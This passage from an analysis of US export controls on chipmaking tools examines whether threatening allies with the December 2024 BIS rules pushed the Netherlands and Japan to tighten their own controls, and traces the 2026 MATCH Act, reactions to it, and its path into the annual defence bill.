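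ASML's shares closed 0.9% higher at €664 after the news (Teng, 2024, *ASML sticks to guidance despite new US curbs on China's tech advancement*). Another Dutch toolmaker, ASM International, also kept its forecasts and said on 4 December that the regulations were largely in line with what it had already assumed (ASM, 2024).

Tokyo Electron does not appear to have issued a comparable statement. Its share price had already risen by as much as 10% on 28 November after press reports that the restrictions would be lighter than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Japan’s Chip Shares Climb on Hopes of Lighter US Curbs on China* (2024). That was its sharpest rise since August. Earlier in November, the company had warned of slowing Chinese demand and the risk of stricter US restrictions, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Cautions on Slowing Demand from China* (2024).

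Tokyo Electron's next results showed little sign of damage. Executives left the full-year sales forecast at ¥2.4 trillion, and China still accounted for a little over 40% of sales in the last quarter of 2024, according to a transcript of the company's *TOELY Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. They expected China's share to fall to around 35% in the following financial year. The chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, attributed the expected weakness to newer Chinese chipmakers pausing their investment. He also said Chinese customers had brought some deliveries forward into 2024. They may have feared new controls, in which case export policy affected the timing of Tokyo Electron's sales even though the December rule exempted its shipments from Japan.

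### An exemption that BIS can withdraw

In Rhodium Group's reading, Washington was telling Japanese, Dutch and German suppliers that they would stay exempt only if their governments adopted matching controls. The firm suggests that if Germany did not adopt the new equipment list, the US could end Germany's exemption in a later update and apply the FDP rules to German exporters.

In the Dutch trade press, van Gerven (2024) took a similar view in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*, writing that the Netherlands and other allies were exempt only because Washington expected them to follow with their own rules. He quotes the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as telling reporters, "We need our allies on board with our controls". He also cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands and Japan had already taken such steps or agreed to do so. That is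 hard to reconcile with Fortune's report a few days earlier that both governments were resisting the toughest restrictions. Both reports could be right if the two governments had accepted most of the equipment list but not the limits on servicing.

The regulation itself contains no such condition. It exempts the 33 countries by name, and only countries outside the list have to show that their controls are equivalent. If the Dutch government approved a sale that the US would have refused, the Dutch exporter would keep its exemption unless BIS amended the list.

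But amending it would be easy. US export control law lets BIS change its regulations without advance notice or public consultation, as BIS did with the December package. It could remove the Netherlands or Japan by deleting one line, and the two FDP rules would then apply to machines shipped from that country. In July the US would have had to write a new rule to carry out its threat against ASML and Tokyo Electron, but by December most of that rule was in force.

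## Does threatening allies with the rule make them tighten their controls?

The argument for threatening allies is that they will tighten their controls only if doing nothing would also hurt them. If American companies have to stop supplying a Chinese fab and their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not, the fab can keep expanding and only the Americans lose business. Rhodium Group writes that BIS widened the de minimis rule in December 2024 to stop foreign suppliers from taking over these sales. Allied governments have little reason to block the sales themselves, because their own companies would lose the revenue while the security benefit would be spread across many countries.

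### Evidence from Chinese import prices

Rhodium looked for signs of the gap in Chinese customs data. Between the first quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2024, the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200%, while ASML's average worldwide price for non-EUV systems rose by roughly 20%. Adjusted for that increase, the average machine China imported still cost at least 2.5 times as much as before.

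Rhodium concludes that Chinese fabs had switched to more advanced machines. To illustrate the possible scale with invented prices, if an older machine costs $10 million and an immersion machine costs $60 million, increasing the immersion share of purchases from one in five to four in five raises the average price from $20 million to $50 million, or 2.5 times as much.

ASML might instead have charged its Chinese customers more as controls tightened. But China accounted for about 90% of ASML's non-EUV system sales in early 2024, so a large mark-up there would also have raised the worldwide average price. The increase was especially large in Shanghai, where SMIC makes its most advanced chips, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei was building a network of chip suppliers.

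This is good evidence that the fabs Washington worried about were stocking up on the best foreign machines they could still buy. It is weaker evidence that foreign suppliers were replacing American ones, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines, so ASML did not take these orders from Applied Materials or Lam Research. Rhodium also found sharp price rises in several other types of equipment, but average prices do not show which companies sold it.

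Prices peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off during 2024. Rhodium suggests that the restrictions the US, Japan and the Netherlands had announced by then may have partly disrupted Chinese access, though buyers who had already stockpiled would also have bought fewer advanced machines. If Rhodium is right, allied controls have an effect, but this doesn't show whether allies need threats to adopt them.

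### The case against pressure

Critics of the threat object that a country's own government should decide what its companies may export. The objection is practical as well as legal, because a government that appears to take orders from Washington has to defend itself at home and may find it harder to agree to the next request, even if it shares the security concern. Dutch ministers insisted in 2024 that they had made their own decisions, which suggests they saw this risk.

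An ally that gives in may also face retaliation from China. Less than 24 hours after BIS issued the December 2024 rules, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US. It also tightened its checks on how American buyers would use graphite. On 9 December China's competition regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia over a takeover it had approved four years earlier.

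The December export bans applied only to the US, but China had also been selectively restricting gallium and germanium exports to the Netherlands since August 2023. It had recently given itself powers much like the de minimis and FDP rules, covering foreign goods that contain specified amounts of Chinese material or are made with Chinese technology. Rhodium interprets these steps partly as a warning to Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers. It doubts that China could enforce such rules abroad, since a host government could refuse visas to Chinese inspectors. But China could still stop shipping minerals, as Toyota had feared, because that would not require inspectors.

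The incentive to design out US parts is harder to assess. Replacing a few American components can bring a tool under the 25% threshold, but under the December rules a toolmaker would have to remove practically every chip, which none can do soon. The stricter test therefore makes small substitutions less worthwhile, but it strengthens the incentive to build a chip supply chain without any American technology, which Chinese companies have the most reason to attempt. Rhodium reports that China's equipment suppliers had already spent years reducing their exposure to the US and stockpiling components.

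Rhodium also concedes that US controls had so far sped up China's campaign to make its own equipment. Combined sales at the five largest listed Chinese makers of wafer-processing equipment had grown at an annualised rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters. One of them, Naura, had revenue of more than $1 billion in two of the previous four quarters.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused, because China was building chip factories rapidly and Western suppliers still took most of the resulting revenue. The growth also came while ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling freely to much of the Chinese market, which weakens the argument that a tighter embargo would trigger substitution. An embargo could still speed up substitution by leaving Chinese fabs with only worse domestic machines. Substitution would take longest in inspection and ion implantation, where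 China's leading companies were still at an early stage in late 2024.

### What the allies did from 2025

In December 2024 Rhodium expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their controls soon, but quietly, to limit Chinese retaliation. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that exporters would need a licence for additional measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April. Japan's trade ministry proposed new controls on chip-related items at the end of January.

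The Trump administration kept up essentially the same demand on servicing that the Biden administration had made. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that US officials had met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining equipment in China.

No general ban on servicing appears to have followed. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would direct US officials to ask allied governments to limit servicing, and in December ASML's servicing business in China was still at stake in the negotiations over the bill. The Dutch government may have refused some licences for spare parts without announcing it. But if it had cut off servicing of advanced Chinese fabs altogether, Congress would have had much less reason to legislate.

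The new controls came soon after the threat, but the timing alone cannot show that the threat caused them. The allies were also responding to Chinese progress in chipmaking, information the US shared with them and incentives in the new US rules, and from early 2025 they faced possible American tariffs. Drafting a control takes months, so a measure announced in January 2025 may have been in preparation before the December rule or even before July. Timing can also hide a threat's effect, since a government that expects a threat may tighten its controls before anyone makes it.

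Statements by the people involved are weak evidence, because allied ministers have reason to deny that they yielded and US officials have reason to take credit. Minutes of the talks would be better evidence, as would a case in which Washington threatened one ally and spared another in a similar position. The zero threshold of October 2023 came close to such a case, because it applied to Dutch immersion machines but not to Japanese ones. The Dutch government later brought those Dutch machines under its own licensing. This overlap is stronger evidence than the timing, although it also fits the Dutch account that the allies coordinated their policy.

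The allies conceded more on new sales than on servicing. One possible reason is that the Dutch licence requirement for two older immersion machines cost ASML almost nothing, whereas a servicing ban would have reduced its income from machines it had already sold. The threat may also have been less credible for servicing, because the FDP rules cannot cover a Dutch engineer's labour.

### The MATCH Act

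The MATCH Act would turn the threat of July 2024 into a legal obligation for the US government. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington state Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April with two Democrats and another Republican (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Baumgartner then offered a milder substitute (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

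All three texts follow the same sequence. US officials list the equipment and Chinese facilities that matter most, then ask every allied country that makes such equipment to adopt matching controls. If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to equipment exported from that country. The definition of equipment includes components, so the bill could also apply to Germany, which supplies ASML with lasers and optics.

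| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Immersion DUV machines | All | All | Defined by control-list entries |
| Servicing at listed Chinese facilities | Licence required, to be denied | Licence required, to be denied | Licence required, no policy of denial |
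| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill also list several kinds of etching and deposition equipment, which is closer to Tokyo Electron's business than to ASML's. The House substitute drops this equipment, though officials could add it back if they found that China does not make comparable machines in high volume. For lithography, the substitute uses the control-list entry for less accurate machines but removes one of the technical limits, so it may cover nearly as many immersion machines as the other two texts.

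The versions also differ in how much discretion they leave the administration. In both House texts, US controls follow automatically unless officials certify that all allied suppliers have complied. Under the Senate bill, officials judge each country separately. Before extending controls to one, they must certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. A president who wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could withhold that certification, and the bill provides no clear remedy.

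If even one ally misses the deadline, the House texts require a US licence for all servicing of covered items at the listed facilities, apparently including work by companies from allies that have complied. The Senate bill requires a licence only for servicing items under the jurisdiction of the country that missed the deadline.

All three texts define servicing very broadly, to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and adjustments to a customer's production process. Among other methods, the House substitute suggests that BIS "clarify" the existing ban on handling items involved in an export violation, but that ban does little about machines sold lawfully. A new statute might give BIS the power it lacks, but the US would still have to enforce the rule against foreign companies. The substitute would have BIS write to the toolmakers' chief executives, setting out the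 penalties.

The bill would make much of the December 2024 approach permanent. Its covered items include foreign equipment containing chips presumed to be made with US tools, and the House substitute mentions removing allies' existing exemptions. BIS can already remove those exemptions, but the bill would require it to extend US controls on a fixed timetable. That makes the threat more credible but leaves less room to bargain. In 2024 the Dutch government could offer controls on two machines and keep talking about servicing. Under the bill, an ally that adopted half of the required controls would still face US restrictions.

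### What a servicing ban would do

The US was betting that Chinese fabs would produce far fewer usable chips without foreign servicing. This is plausible for equipment as delicate as an immersion scanner, but there is little evidence for it. Rhodium doesn't estimate how quickly output would fall.

The withdrawal of American engineers in October 2022 offers a partial test. Yangtze Memory was one of the companies they left, and losing American support evidently did not shut it down. Two years later one of its subsidiaries was developing high-bandwidth memory, and the 2026 bills still named the company as working on advanced chips. But Dutch and Japanese engineers could still work there, so a ban covering all foreign suppliers would be considerably harsher.

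The 150-day deadline would also give Chinese fabs time to buy spare parts, train their own technicians and order more machines. The rise in import prices before the restrictions of late 2023 shows how readily they used earlier opportunities. The bill's drafters anticipated this, and officials who wanted to extend the deadline would have to explain what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

### Reactions to the bill

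Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office presented the bill as a way to close critical gaps in export controls in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). FDD Action, which supports the bill, likewise described an "allied gap" in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). Commercial fairness is also part of the argument. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* summarises the bill's stated goal as stopping China from buying advanced tools from non-US suppliers, which puts American producers at a disadvantage. The House substitute would also forbid officials to extend the deadline in a way that harmed US companies' technological lead over allied competitors. This lends some support to the 2024 complaint by ASML's chief executive that US demands had become more economically motivated.

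The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act an unacceptable attempt to exercise US jurisdiction abroad, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on export controls through discussion and no country should impose them unilaterally. Dutch members of parliament urged their government to resist the bill, and some called for protective measures at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure as ASML, but 葉 reports no public objection from the Japanese government.

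ASML argues that cutting China off would backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking, but Ricketts says keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. Both could be right over different periods, since a fab that loses ASML's machines produces less at first but has more reason to buy a Chinese replacement.

ASML also has a lot of money at stake. China provides about 20% of its sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could reduce its 2028 revenue by 10%. If China's share would otherwise stay the same, ASML would lose about half its Chinese sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

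Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing denounced the American plans in July as a threat to global supply chains. State media have since emphasised the dispute between the allies. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) portrays the bill as an attempt to force other countries to follow Washington's controls.

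葉 reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House answered EU complaints by describing the bill as an initiative of Congress. This response lets the administration benefit from the pressure without having to defend it, but allies may also take it as a sign that a future president would enforce the law reluctantly.

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add the MATCH Act and two other China-related chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 12 November House speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China after a spy scandal (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

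*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one the measures needed to join the package. The negotiated version gives allies 150 days, as in the original bills, but softens the servicing ban by letting ASML and other companies service restricted tools in China with US permission. As of 5 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and its leaders hoped to hold the final vote before the holidays. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied Congress to remove another chip measure from the same annual bill.
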